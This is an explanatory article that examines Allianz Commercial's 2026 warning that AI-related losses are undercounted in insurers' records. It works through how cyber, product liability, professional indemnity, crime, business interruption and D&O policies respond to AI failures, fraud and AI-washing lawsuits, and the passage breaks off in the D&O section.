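# Allianz Commercial's warning that AI losses are hidden inside existing insurance policies

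## What did Allianz Commercial say, and what did it base the warning on?

Allianz Commercial is the arm of the German insurer Allianz that covers companies. On 19 November 2026 it published a report, *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*, together with a warning about gaps in insurers' own records. Companies now use AI in vehicle safety systems, warehouses and legal work, and criminals use it for fraud. Insurers bear some of the resulting losses. According to Allianz Commercial, insurers have confirmed few AI losses so far, but the real risk is greater than that small number suggests, because AI's part in a loss is hard to establish and insurers may file the loss under an older heading, such as cyber or product liability.

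### How a loss becomes a number in an insurer's books

Insurers sell companies cover in separate lines of business, which are classes of insurance with their own policies, prices and claims records. Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty, which now trades as part of Allianz Commercial, counted nine lines of its own in *Global claims review 2022* (2022).

The November warning lists four types of insurance, all of which existed before companies began to use AI widely. Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on, or failures of, computer systems and data. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, and often against the company itself when investors sue over its shares. Product liability insurance covers injury or damage caused by a product the insured company made or sold. Crime insurance covers money or property lost to theft or fraud.

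Suppose a manufacturer has a product liability policy that pays up to €10 million (the figures in this example are invented). One of its machines injures a worker, who sues. The manufacturer notifies its insurer, and a claims handler opens a file under product liability because the manufacturer bought that type of policy. The handler records a cause of loss and sets a reserve of €2 million. A reserve is money an insurer sets aside for a claim it expects to pay but has not yet settled. Handlers adjust this estimate as evidence arrives. Three years later, the two sides settle for €1.5 million, the insurer pays, and the handler closes the file.

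Even before the accident, the insurer's exposure was larger than either of those sums. Exposure is the total an insurer could have to pay under the policies it has sold, whether or not the losses have happened. It was €10 million on this policy alone, and the insurer may have sold thousands of similar ones. An insurer can therefore have a large exposure to AI and very few AI claims, even if every claim has been filed correctly, because the accidents may not have happened yet or the lawsuits may still be coming.

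### The statement of 19 November

The press release, which appears in full in LiveNews.co.nz's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026), quotes two Allianz Commercial executives. Thomas Lillelund, the chief executive, said the low number of AI claims confirmed so far "hides the true extent of exposures for businesses". Michael Daum, who heads the company's AI Risk and Claims Center of Excellence, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". A confirmed AI loss here means one where the insurer has established that an AI system played a part.

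Lillelund and Daum were making different points. Lillelund was talking about exposure, which always exceeds claims, whether the risk is AI or fire. Daum was talking about losses, and he gave two reasons for thinking the confirmed count is too low. He said many incidents have already happened and gone "under the radar", and that losses tend to lag behind a new risk, so a wave of future claims is building. An insurer could in principle test the first reason by reopening old files, but the second is a forecast. The iceberg image covers both, which makes the warning sound like a single finding although part of it is closer to a prediction.

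The firmest part of the release concerns claims Allianz Commercial has already received. The company said it is tracking AI-related claims "with substantial values in the millions of euros" and gave two kinds of example: road accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Netzwoche's *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (2026), a report in a Swiss IT magazine, says the millions are reserve values, meaning what Allianz Commercial expects to pay rather than what it has paid. Neither the release nor the report makes clear whether the millions apply to each claim or to all of them together.

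Both examples also rest on allegations. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes the vehicle case, in which a truck crash victim claimed that a driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot. An insurer has to set aside reserves for a lawsuit like that even if the system turns out to have worked perfectly. The AI-related claims that Allianz is tracking are therefore a wider group than losses in which AI played a part, and courts may find that AI played no part in some of them. Counting every tracked claim would overstate AI losses, whereas Allianz Commercial warns that they are undercounted. The overcount is probably smaller than the undercount, but nobody has measured either.

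However, Allianz Commercial acknowledged that current claims data would not put AI among the top 20 loss drivers (the causes of claims) for commercial insurers. *Fire, natural catastrophes and faulty workmanship top causes of insurance claims*, a 2022 release from Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty, lists the biggest causes by value over the preceding five years as fire and explosion, natural catastrophes, and faulty workmanship or maintenance.

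AI can appear in a table like that only if somebody records it as a cause. Hinton reports that, according to the Allianz study, most insurers are not yet set up to track claims driven by AI. Because the records were not designed to identify AI losses, neither sceptics nor Allianz Commercial can use the top-20 result to show whether those losses are small or large.

In its press release, Allianz Commercial says only that "some losses may be recorded under established categories". The wording is stronger elsewhere. Hinton quotes the full report as calling AI losses "frequently underreported, difficult to quantify or attribute", and writes in his own summary that "most AI losses are hidden under other categories". The headline of Rosanes (2026), *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, presents the possibility as fact.

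The rest of the release is supporting material. It sets out a scheme of four categories of AI loss and cites outside counts of AI incidents and lawsuits, which have risen steeply. It also has kind words for the technology: companies that use AI to prevent and detect attacks have "materially lower" breach and business interruption costs, according to Allianz Commercial's analysis of its claims. (Business interruption means income lost and extra costs borne while a firm cannot operate normally.)

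### The "grey area" argument of July 2026

Daum had made the main argument four months earlier. Allianz's *AI Risk*, an article from July 2026, describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI's involvement is "difficult, if not impossible, to prove". The trade site Insurance Thought Leadership carried the article under his byline as *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* and gave his role as global head of cyber claims. His background is relevant because the argument is strongest for cyber.

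The argument is roughly that criminals now have AI tools that write persuasive phishing messages (fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and help develop malware, and it would be strange if they did not use them. But a claims handler who sees a phishing email after the money has gone usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Daum therefore calls AI's involvement across the whole body of claims "highly likely, even if it remains difficult to prove" in a single case.

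Reasoning from a group to its members in this way is sound. If investigators knew that half of all successful phishing emails came from AI tools, an insurer could say that about half of its phishing claims involved AI, even if it couldn't identify any of them. But the argument depends on knowing the overall share, and the July article doesn't give it, so "highly likely" could mean a tenth of claims or nine tenths.

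Even when AI was involved in a loss, it may not have added to the cost. If AI wrote the email but a competent human fraudster would have got the money anyway, the insurer pays no more than it would have without AI. Daum partly concedes this when he describes AI as emerging across many insurance products "often not as the direct cause, but as an aggravating factor", since an aggravating factor accounts for only part of a loss. To measure hidden AI losses, an insurer would have to find the claims that involved AI and then decide what share of each one to attribute to it, which looks harder than finding them.

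Allianz Commercial's warning became more certain between July and November. In July, it described the claims picture as "relatively calm" and said claims data "may underestimate" the underlying risk. By November, it said the confirmed losses were "almost certainly" only a small part of the total. Unlike the July article, the release in LiveNews.co.nz reports claims worth millions, rising counts of incidents and lawsuits, and an estimate that certain cases could cost US$100 million. This evidence shows that AI claims exist and are becoming more common, but it doesn't measure the hidden losses that "almost certainly" referred to.

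Allianz (2018) had already predicted, in a report on the rise of robots, that AI would create new loss and liability scenarios, make businesses more vulnerable to cyber-attacks and technical failure, and shift responsibility from people to machines and their manufacturers. In 2026, Allianz also has actual claims, which it did not have in 2018.

### Why the Risk Barometer does not fill the gap

Allianz Commercial also cites its annual survey of business worries as evidence. For the *Allianz risk barometer 2026* (2026), it questioned 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories during October and November 2025, and let each pick up to three risks. AI ranked second, named by 32% of respondents, up from tenth place and 10% a year earlier. According to the November release, no other risk in the 2026 survey rose as far from the year before.

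AI ranked second among worries but outside the top 20 causes of loss, and Allianz Commercial attributes the gap to hidden or delayed losses. In the release, the company describes how a small error rate can quickly turn into a large number of problems once AI is embedded in everyday processes. It then writes, "This explains why AI soared from #10 to #2". That may be right, but respondents were choosing risks from a list, and a choice of AI counts the same whether the reason is losses at the respondent's own firm, a newspaper article, or repeated questions from the board.

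The survey's respondents were Allianz customers, brokers and trade organisations, along with risk consultants, underwriters, managers and claims experts from Allianz Commercial and other parts of the group. They know a lot about risk, but they are not a random sample of businesses, and some of them work for the company that issued the warning. If Allianz's own staff had come to believe by the autumn of 2025 that existing policies contained hidden AI losses, their answers would reflect that belief, and the survey would then look like independent support for it.

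The survey's other rankings also suggest that concern about a risk only loosely tracks the losses it causes. Natural catastrophes slipped to fifth place in 2026, which Allianz Commercial (2026) put down partly to a quieter hurricane season in 2025, although one mild season does little to change the long-run cost of hurricanes. Business interruption fell to third, its first time outside the top two. Yet its losses are large, and Allianz Commercial can measure them very well. The company's *News and insights* lists a study of almost 8,000 business interruption claims over five years, worth almost €7 billion in total. AI ranked above business interruption in the survey, even though AI's claims record was too thin to make the top 20.

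Close to half of the Barometer's respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and a fifth thought the opposite. AI's high rank means that many people put it among their three main concerns. The survey contains no amounts of money, so it can neither confirm nor refute a statement about the size of insured losses. It does give some indication of how fast AI has come to the attention of people who buy and sell insurance, which may well affect how many of them start looking for AI in an insurance claim.

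### What the US$100 million refers to

After describing the vehicle accidents and the shareholder lawsuits, Allianz Commercial wrote in its November release that these cases could easily lead to "total insurance industry losses in the region of US$100mn". Readers have understood this figure in different ways. On a quick reading, it covers all the cases together, which would put the whole industry's AI losses at about US$100 million.

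The journalists who covered the report read it differently. According to Hinton, cases like the truck crash or a lawsuit over AI washing (overstating or misrepresenting what a company's AI can do) "could each cost the industry about $100 million". Netzwoche also puts the cost of individual cases at around US$100 million, but adds that this is a possible scenario, not a confirmed loss. The Netzwoche article deserves a little less weight because its byline lists the magazine's own AI bot alongside a human journalist. Hinton's article deserves more because he quotes wording from the full report that is not in the press release, so he evidently worked from the report itself.

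The word "total" also makes more sense if the US$100 million is a figure per case. Large companies seldom buy all their liability cover from one insurer. Several insurers each cover part of the risk and pass some of it on to reinsurers, which insure the insurers. When a big shareholder lawsuit settles, many firms share the bill, so giving the size of the case means adding up their shares. "Total insurance industry losses" is a natural way to describe that sum for a single case.

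The best interpretation is that one serious case of either kind could cost all the insurers involved about US$100 million in total. This figure is a judgement about what might happen, not an amount anyone has paid. It is also not Allianz Commercial's own share or its reserve, which is in the millions of euros. Nor does it indicate how many AI losses are hidden. A lawsuit of that size over an AI system is probably among the AI losses least likely to go unnoticed, because the dispute is about AI.

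### What is missing, and what Allianz stands to gain

The press release doesn't give the number of AI claims, their total value, or any estimate, even as a range, of the share of AI losses that is hidden. Neither Hinton's nor Netzwoche's account of the full report contains any of these figures. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI-bedingte Schäden wachsen rasant*, the German news agency dpa said that the current size of AI losses is unknown, and that the report's view of known incidents as the tip of an iceberg is an assumption.

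Allianz Commercial's release on AI losses gives two kinds of example and an order of magnitude, far less detail than the company had published on business interruption six weeks earlier. *Companies Experience Sharp Increase in Business Interruption Losses* (2026) reported that the average claim was more than €850,000, around 70% above the average claim for the accompanying property damage, and that fire and explosion accounted for more than 40% of the total value. The company could produce those figures because claims handlers had recorded the cause and amount in thousands of files. The lack of similar figures for AI is what one would expect if AI losses are poorly recorded, as the company warns, or if there are few of them to count.

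Allianz Commercial has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Business insurance company* page lists cyber, liability, property and financial lines (which include D&O) among the products it sells, and it also offers risk consulting. A client who fears unseen AI losses may buy more of these products and services, or accept a higher price for them. In its summary of the November report, the group promises advice on how to "understand, manage and transfer" AI-related risks, and a business transfers a risk mainly by insuring it. But the warning is also somewhat unflattering to insurers, because if ordinary policies contain unrecognised AI losses, insurers, including Allianz, have been taking on a risk that they did not measure and may not have charged for.

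Allianz is also a large user of AI, and has had a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, since January 2026. Business Wire reported that the two companies are building AI agents to handle work such as claims processing in motor and health insurance, with Allianz employees taking over sensitive or complex cases. This is a competing interest, since a firm that is handing claims work to AI has little reason to make the technology look dangerous. dpa noted that the November report came out on the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, but nothing in its story suggests that the timing was more than coincidence. The two companies are also designing systems that log every decision, along with the reasons and data behind it, so that Allianz can trace what its own AI did. If Allianz's customers kept similar logs, its claims handlers would face far less of a grey area.

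The best reason to take the warning seriously despite these interests is that Allianz Commercial can see its own claims files, which can hold engineers' findings, lawyers' letters and settlement terms that never become public. Hinton describes a large retailer that lost the use of a supply-chain platform in an outage that AI had not caused. The loss grew because the retailer had been relying on AI on that platform to run its forecasting, inventory and warehouses. A newspaper reader would not have counted this as an AI loss, but Daum and his colleagues could because they had handled the claim. Outsiders cannot tell how many more such cases are in the files, and Allianz Commercial has not yet given a number.

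## Which policies pay when AI causes or worsens a loss?

The retailer could claim for the outage whether or not its policy mentioned AI. Most business policies cover events and types of harm, such as an injury, a theft, a client's lawsuit or a week without computers. A fire policy, for example, covers a fire that starts in a toaster without mentioning toasters. If a covered event happens, the insurer pays regardless of the technology involved, unless an exclusion (wording that removes a stated risk from cover) applies.

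A policy's trigger is the event that activates its coverage. The policyholder has to show that the trigger occurred and what it cost. The policyholder then bears the first part of the loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a maximum called the limit.

### Allianz Commercial's four categories

Allianz Commercial's November report sorts AI losses by the part that AI played in them. The release in LiveNews.co.nz defines four categories:

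- In a direct AI loss, the AI system is the main cause of the harm because it did, decided, recommended or produced something wrong. An example is AI-generated advice that costs somebody money.
- In an AI-related loss, AI matters, but the loss comes out of a wider business, legal, governance or reputational problem, or one involving a third party. Shareholder lawsuits over AI washing belong here.
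- In an AI-accelerated loss, somebody uses AI to carry out or scale up an attack or a fraud, for instance with a deepfake (a fabricated video or recording of a real person).
- In an AI-dependency loss, something other than AI starts the trouble, and the company's reliance on AI, without a good fallback, makes it last longer or cost more.

The release calls this "a common language for AI losses", which it can be only if different insurers would give the same loss the same label. They might not if a lawyer files court papers citing cases that an AI tool invented. The loss looks direct because the tool produced something false, but it also looks AI-related because the court punishes the lawyer for failing to check the citations, which is a failure of supervision. The label depends on whether the tool or the lawyer was the "primary" cause, and reasonable claims handlers could disagree about that.

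Some losses fit two categories even without a disagreement. Suppose criminals use an AI-written email to break into a company whose warehouses run on AI, and the warehouses stop working for a week. AI accelerated the attack, and dependence on AI lengthened the stoppage. An insurer can record the loss in both categories, but if it adds the category totals together, it will count this loss twice.

Hinton describes a different overlap, between AI and older claim labels. If a facial recognition tool violates people's privacy, the resulting claim could count as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

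The four categories are based on how AI contributed to a loss, but which policy pays depends on what happened and to whom, so none of the categories corresponds to a line of business. A direct AI loss might be a broken leg, bad tax advice or a deleted database, and each would normally fall under a different policy.

### Cyber insurance

A cyber policy usually has two parts. One pays the company's own costs after an incident, such as investigators, lawyers, letters to affected customers and lost income. The other pays when customers or business partners bring claims against the company.

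The usual triggers are a security failure, in which someone gets into a system without permission, and a privacy breach, in which the company exposes or misuses personal data. Broader policies also cover system failure, an outage without an attacker. The policyholder typically has to notify the insurer promptly, show what happened (often with a forensic firm's report) and document its costs.

AI can cause or contribute to any of these events. If an employee reveals a password in response to a phishing email and an intruder uses it, that is a security failure whether a person or a model wrote the email. An employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot may cause a privacy breach. An AI agent that has too many permissions and deletes a live database causes a system failure.

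A policy that covers only attacks doesn't cover a large part of AI risk. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, points out that AI can do harm through flawed output while working as designed, with no malicious actor involved. If a shop's chatbot promises customers refunds that the shop never offered, the shop loses money but would struggle to show a security failure, because nobody broke in and the computers kept running. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check what counts as a covered "security failure" when AI is a contributing cause.

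Cyber insurers were already paying a good deal for incidents without an attacker before the current warning. Such incidents, which include technical failures and the wrongful collection or processing of data, made up a record 28% of the value of large cyber claims in 2024, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025). The release doesn't give a figure for incidents involving AI, so the 28% doesn't measure AI losses. But it does show that a claim would be fairly ordinary if an AI system crashed or mishandled personal data.

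### Product liability insurance and the new EU rules

Product liability insurance covers claims for injury or property damage that a victim blames on the policyholder's product. The policyholder has to show its insurer that the claim concerns its product, that the policy covers that type of harm, and normally that the harm happened during the policy period. The victim, not the policyholder, has to prove that the product was defective, and the insurer usually pays for lawyers to contest that claim.

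Hinton lists the truck crash blamed on a driver-assistance system as a direct AI loss. He does not name the manufacturer or the court. Two policies could plausibly be involved. The truck operator's motor insurance covers injuries its driver causes, with or without AI, and product liability insurance covers the company that made the truck or the system.

When a sensor system misses a vehicle, the product liability insurer has to ask whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the crash, just as it would if a brake hose had burst. The policy can cover both failures even if it never mentions AI. The missed detection can be harder to prove, because a burst hose is still in the wreck, while the sensor system leaves evidence only if it saved its data.

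That proof is about to become easier in the European Union. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that made producers liable for damage from defective products even if they had not been careless. The old law defined products as movable goods and electricity, so lawyers argued about whether software counted. The new definition expressly includes software, whether it sits in a device or runs in the cloud, and the directive's introductory text names AI systems as an example. The developer of an AI system is therefore a manufacturer, with the same kind of liability as the maker of the truck. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

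A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the claimant can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control.

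Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so a truck already on the road stays under the old ones. The directive will probably take years to affect insurers' figures, because accidents must first happen and the resulting cases must be heard in court before it can affect claims.

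The directive gives only individuals a right to compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A company that loses money because of a bad AI forecast therefore can't claim under the directive and has to rely on its contract or on the law of negligence.

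An insurer that has promised to pay whatever its policyholder legally owes for injuries takes on more risk when the law expands that liability, even if the policy stays the same. Whether a policy written for physical goods also covers a software developer depends on its wording.

### Professional indemnity insurance

Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers losses that a client suffers from faulty advice or services. The client's claim, rather than the mistake, usually triggers the cover. The policyholder must receive and report the claim while the policy is in force, and show that it concerns the professional services named in the policy. The insurer then defends the claim, and pays if the policyholder is found liable or if the insurer agrees to settle.

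An engineer who passes on a wrong load calculation has made a professional error, whether the calculation came from an AI tool or a junior colleague. The client's complaint is about the engineer's work, and the client may never learn how the error arose. The case is harder when a firm's chatbot advises a client and no professional sees the exchange. One of Chubb's questions for buyers is whether an AI-generated error falls within the policy's definition of "professional services".

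This trigger can also produce a long delay. If a consultant gives bad AI-assisted advice in 2026 and the client discovers the damage and sues in 2029, the 2029 policy normally pays. There is no claim to record until then, so Michael Daum's forecast of a future wave is partly based on a delay that is ordinary for this type of cover.

The best-known examples involve law firms. Courts have sanctioned some for filings with AI-generated citations, according to Hinton. The dpa story in Ostfriesen-Zeitung also describes law firms that got into legal trouble over false statements in AI-assisted filings. David Ackerman, who heads financial lines claims at Allianz Commercial, says "AI output should not be taken as gospel".

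However, a sanction isn't necessarily an insured loss. Professional indemnity policies commonly exclude fines and penalties, and some legal systems forbid insuring them. A claim is more likely to come from the client, who might lose the case or have to pay another firm to redo the work. The client would have to show that the false citations caused the loss, which is difficult if the case was hopeless anyway. Treating sanctioned law firms as insured AI losses would therefore count many events that cost insurers nothing.

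### Crime insurance

Crime insurance normally applies to losses discovered during the policy period. The policyholder has to show that money was lost, how much was lost, and that a dishonest act of a type listed in the policy directly caused the loss.

Insurers distinguish between a thief who breaks into an account and one who tricks an employee into sending the money. They call the trick social engineering, and many crime policies cover it only through an optional extension with a sublimit, a lower limit for one type of loss.

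The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million to such a trick in 2024, when, according to Hinton, a deepfake video call deceived an employee in Hong Kong. This is an AI-accelerated loss in Allianz Commercial's scheme, and probably the clearest of the named cases, because the deepfake was the means of deception rather than just a possible factor. Hinton doesn't report whether Arup had crime insurance or recovered any of the money.

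A crime insurer would treat the Arup case much like one involving a forged letter, because somebody impersonated a colleague and an employee paid. The sublimit matters more than how the impersonation was done. A company with a £25 million crime policy and a £1 million sublimit for social engineering would recover at most £1 million of a loss like Arup's. The insurer would then record a £1 million payment for a £20 million fraud, so claims payments are a poor guide to the economic cost of AI fraud even when everybody knows AI was involved.

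AI could still raise questions about the wording of a crime policy. Chubb suggests asking whether AI-generated output counts as an "instruction" under the policy. A policy might also require that the fraudster deceived an employee, in which case it might not cover a fraud that deceived an AI agent handling the victim's payments.

### Business interruption insurance

Companies can buy business interruption cover as part of a property policy or a cyber policy. Property policies normally pay only when the interruption results from physical damage, such as a warehouse fire. An AI system that stops working usually hasn't caused any physical damage, so this cover doesn't pay. Cyber policies cover interruptions caused by an attack or, in broader versions, a system failure. An extension called contingent or dependent business interruption covers outages at a supplier.

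Under a cyber policy, the company must usually show that the interruption outlasted a waiting period, often several hours, which works like a deductible measured in time. It must also estimate what it would have earned without the interruption. According to Allianz Commercial, business interruption accounts for more than half of the value of cyber claims.

The retailer's outage began at an IT service provider, according to Netzwoche, so cover for outages at suppliers was probably the important part of its insurance. Hinton says the distribution centres then went back to paper, staff picked the wrong products, stock records became unreliable, and deliveries ran late. In a second case, a cyberattack forced staff at a large company to process millions of dollars in transactions with pen and paper. Hinton doesn't say how much the company lost.

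Daum thinks dependence on AI contributed more to these losses than the original outage or attack. That may be so, but it depends heavily on the comparison. A warehouse with conventional software would also have gone back to paper when its system failed, so the AI part of the loss is only the amount by which the retailer did worse than that warehouse would have. If the comparison is with a company that never used computers, almost any outage at a modern company counts as an AI loss.

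There is reason to expect AI to add some cost, because a company that has left forecasting to a model for several years may no longer employ anyone who can do it by hand, and its staff cannot reproduce the model's output manually. This seems to describe the retailer, which relied on AI for its forecasting. It is less clear that it describes the firm with the pens and paper, since Hinton mentions no particular AI system there, and a bank that lost its mainframe in 1995 would have faced much the same disruption.

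None of this affects the payment, because the insurer pays one sum for the interruption and does not need to divide it between the outage and the company's dependence on AI.

### A worked example

One AI failure can cause losses that fall under several policies, as an invented example shows. A software supplier runs a wholesaler's ordering and warehouse system. One evening, the supplier's AI agent writes and installs a faulty update, and three things go wrong.

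First, the system orders far too much stock. The wholesaler has to sell the surplus below cost, loses €3 million and claims the money from the supplier. Second, the update exposes customer records on the supplier's servers, and the supplier spends €700,000 on investigators, lawyers and notifications. Third, the system crashes, and the supplier needs five days to restore it. The wholesaler loses €120,000 a day, or €600,000 in all.

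In this example, the supplier is legally liable for the surplus stock, the wholesaler's cyber policy covers system failures at suppliers, and no exclusion applies. Each limit applies to the amount left after the deductible or waiting period.

| Loss | Policy that responds | Amount | Deductible or waiting period | Limit | Insurer pays | Business bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus stock | Supplier's professional indemnity | €3,000,000 | €100,000 | €2,500,000 | €2,500,000 | €500,000 |
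| Data breach | Supplier's cyber | €700,000 | €50,000 | €5,000,000 | €650,000 | €50,000 |
| Five-day stoppage | Wholesaler's cyber | €600,000 | 12 hours (€60,000) | €500,000 | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| Total | | €4,300,000 | | | €3,650,000 | €650,000 |

For the surplus stock, €2.9 million remains after the deductible, but the policy's limit is €2.5 million. The supplier must pay the other €400,000 as well as the €100,000 deductible. The wholesaler's cyber insurer deducts half a day's loss, which leaves €540,000, and pays its limit of €500,000.

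Small changes in policy wording can change what insurers pay by hundreds of thousands of euros. If the wholesaler's policy covered only attacks, its insurer would pay nothing for the stoppage, and the insurers' total would fall to €3.15 million. The wholesaler could add the €600,000 to its claim against the supplier, but the supplier's professional indemnity policy has already paid its limit, so the supplier would have to pay that money itself. An insurer that does pay the wholesaler can normally try to recover its €500,000 from the supplier, but the supplier's policy wouldn't cover that either.

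Product liability insurance pays nothing here because nobody got hurt and nothing broke. If the faulty update had sent a warehouse robot into a worker, product liability would probably have been the first policy to apply. Crime insurance doesn't pay either, because nobody stole anything. The €4.3 million loss leads to three claims from two companies, possibly with three different insurers, under policies that didn't have to mention AI.

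### AXA XL's four scenarios

Four loss scenarios from another insurer provide a check on this allocation. AXA XL (2026), the French insurer AXA's division for property, casualty and specialty risks, included them in a report on AI published in September with the security consultancy S-RM. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists them as a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach involving AI, a defective output that causes loss to a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider.

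All four scenarios plausibly fit the lines described above. The fraud belongs under crime insurance, or under a cyber policy with an extension for social engineering. The breach belongs under cyber. The defective output belongs under professional indemnity if the third party loses money and under product liability if someone is hurt. The outage belongs under contingent business interruption cover. The hypothetical supplier's faulty update combines versions of the last three scenarios.

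AXA XL doesn't say which policy pays in which scenario. Hinton treats this omission as a finding, because an insurer has described four ways for AI to cause a loss without saying publicly who pays. Another possible explanation, compatible with Hinton's, is that no insurer could give a general answer, because two companies with the same loss may have bought different extensions and limits.

The comparison also shows a difficulty in Allianz Commercial's scheme. An outage at an AI provider counts as an AI-dependency loss if a power cut caused it, but not if a faulty model update did, because the initial event then involved AI. The customer's experience and insurance claim would be identical in both cases. AXA XL's list, however, has no obvious place for AI-washing suits, which Allianz Commercial's scheme includes.

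Chubb goes further than either of them, saying that single AI incidents "frequently" trigger cyber, crime, D&O, technology E&O, media and general liability policies at the same time. The worked example shows that one fault can trigger several policies, but establishing that this happens frequently would require claims data rather than a list of scenarios.

AXA XL's report also covers what the policyholder has to prove. Joani Green of S-RM warns in Hinton's article that "traditional logs may not be enough to understand what happened", and the report recommends keeping records of prompts, responses and the tools an AI system used. In the worked example, the supplier would need such records to explain why its system ordered too much stock. But many claims don't require that explanation. The victim of a data breach can prove that an intruder got in and what the clean-up cost, and its insurer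 may pay even if neither finds out whether the intruder used AI.

### Does AI also lower losses?

Allianz Commercial says that using AI to prevent and detect cyberattacks saves money, pointing to lower costs at companies that do so. This is plausible. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and the damage grows the longer they remain inside the network, so a tool that detects them sooner should reduce the loss.

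The November release gives no figure for the saving. Companies that buy AI security tools probably also have bigger security teams and better backups, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of all three to the tools. German industry figures that Allianz Commercial quoted in 2025 have a similar problem. Losses at companies with cyber insurance rose by around 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250%. But insurers often require security measures before they sell a policy, so insurance is not the only difference between insured companies and the rest.

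According to the November 2026 release in LiveNews.co.nz, an "AI-enhanced" ransomware attack that gets as far as data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times more than an incident that the victim detects and contains early. This ratio needs particular care because Daum used it, in almost the same words, about ransomware in general in Allianz Commercial's September 2025 release.

It seems much more likely that somebody added "AI-enhanced" to an old sentence than that Allianz Commercial analysed AI-enhanced attacks separately and arrived at the same round number. Daum argued in July that claims handlers usually cannot prove whether criminals used AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate a ratio for AI-enhanced attacks without knowing which attacks used AI.

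In either version, the ratio compares late detection with early detection. It could mean €10 million against €10,000, and "can be" suggests an extreme case rather than an average. The ratio supports spending on early detection of any kind, because it doesn't compare AI attacks with ordinary attacks or AI detection with ordinary detection.

The 2025 release offers better evidence for early detection. Allianz Commercial reported that the severity of its cyber claims fell by more than 50% in the first half of that year and the frequency of large claims by around 30%. It credited years of investment by larger companies in security, detection and response, without singling out AI. AI tools may well have contributed, but their successes are even harder to find in claims files than AI's failures, because an attack that a tool stops within the first hour may cost less than the deductible. The insurer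 then pays nothing and may never hear of the attack.

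## How do claims about AI reach directors' and officers' insurance?

A shareholder lawsuit over AI leaves much more in an insurer's files than an attack that a security tool stops early. The record starts with a public complaint in which investors explain what they think the company got wrong about AI. The bill usually goes to the company's directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers. In a November release published by LiveNews.co.nz, Allianz Commercial called D&O "one of the most visible areas for AI-related losses".

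### Whom a D&O policy covers

A D&O policy for a listed company normally has three parts, known as Sides A, B and C. Side A pays directors and officers directly when their company cannot cover their legal costs and liabilities, for example because it is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company when it has covered those costs and liabilities. Side C protects the company itself, usually only against claims about its shares or other securities.

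The insurer mainly pays for lawyers and settlements. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, but only after a final court ruling that it occurred, and a settlement ends the case before that happens.

Side C matters most in AI suits because investors nearly always sue the company along with its executives. Side A matters more in a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, such as for failing to oversee its use of AI. Any settlement goes to the company, which often cannot lawfully pay it on the directors' behalf.

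### An AI-washing suit, step by step

*AI-Related Securities Suit Hits Israeli Web Development Platform* (2026), an article on the D&O liability blog The D&O Diary, describes a shareholder's lawsuit against Wix.com, an Israeli company that provides software for building websites. The shareholder alleges that Wix promoted itself as a leader in AI-powered web development while rivals' AI tools were overtaking its own. Wix launched Harmony, an AI site builder, in January 2026.

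The correction came on 13 May 2026, when Wix reported earnings and revenue below expectations. It told analysts that Harmony had "holes" and "missing capabilities" and that professional developers were using competing AI tools. The shares fell by about 27%.

On 24 July the shareholder sued Wix and some of its directors and officers in a federal court in Illinois. Wix is an Israeli company, but Allianz Commercial's *Key risk trends for Directors and Officers in 2025* points out that US securities law applies to any company with shares on a US exchange. The suit is a proposed securities class action, in which one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during a set period (here, 19 February 2025 to 12 May 2026). The shareholder says Wix overstated how competitive its AI products were and understated what they cost to develop and promote, so that people who bought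 shares in that period paid too much.

The suit relies on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Investors have to show that a statement was misleading, that it mattered to the share price, that the defendants made it knowingly or recklessly, and that the deception caused a loss. Proving the last point could be hard for Wix's investors, because the news of 13 May also included weakness in the company's developer business. They can recover only the part of the 27% loss caused by the truth about its AI coming out.

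From here, the claim proceeds much as it would without AI. The company notifies its current insurer, as it would under a professional indemnity policy, and the insurer opens a D&O claim and sets a reserve. The company pays its legal fees until it has used up its retention (the usual D&O word for a deductible), and then the insurer pays them. In most US policies, legal fees count towards the limit, so a long defence leaves less for a settlement.

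The defendants normally ask the judge to dismiss the case before the two sides exchange documents. If the judge refuses, the investors seek approval to represent the whole class, and the parties usually settle before trial. The Wix suit was at the start of this process when The D&O Diary described it in July.

The D&O Diary describes AI-washing claims as "entirely conventional securities class action lawsuits" apart from their subject. That helps explain why they fall within standard D&O policies, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Key lawsuits, claims trends and expected changes impacting D&O coverage in 2026* (2026).

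### Suits over harm that AI does to the business

A company can also be sued for saying too little about AI. Allianz Commercial's release mentions cases over a firm's "failure to anticipate and disclose the adverse impact of AI". Unlike in suits over AI washing, the plaintiffs allege that AI is damaging the business and that executives are keeping this from investors.

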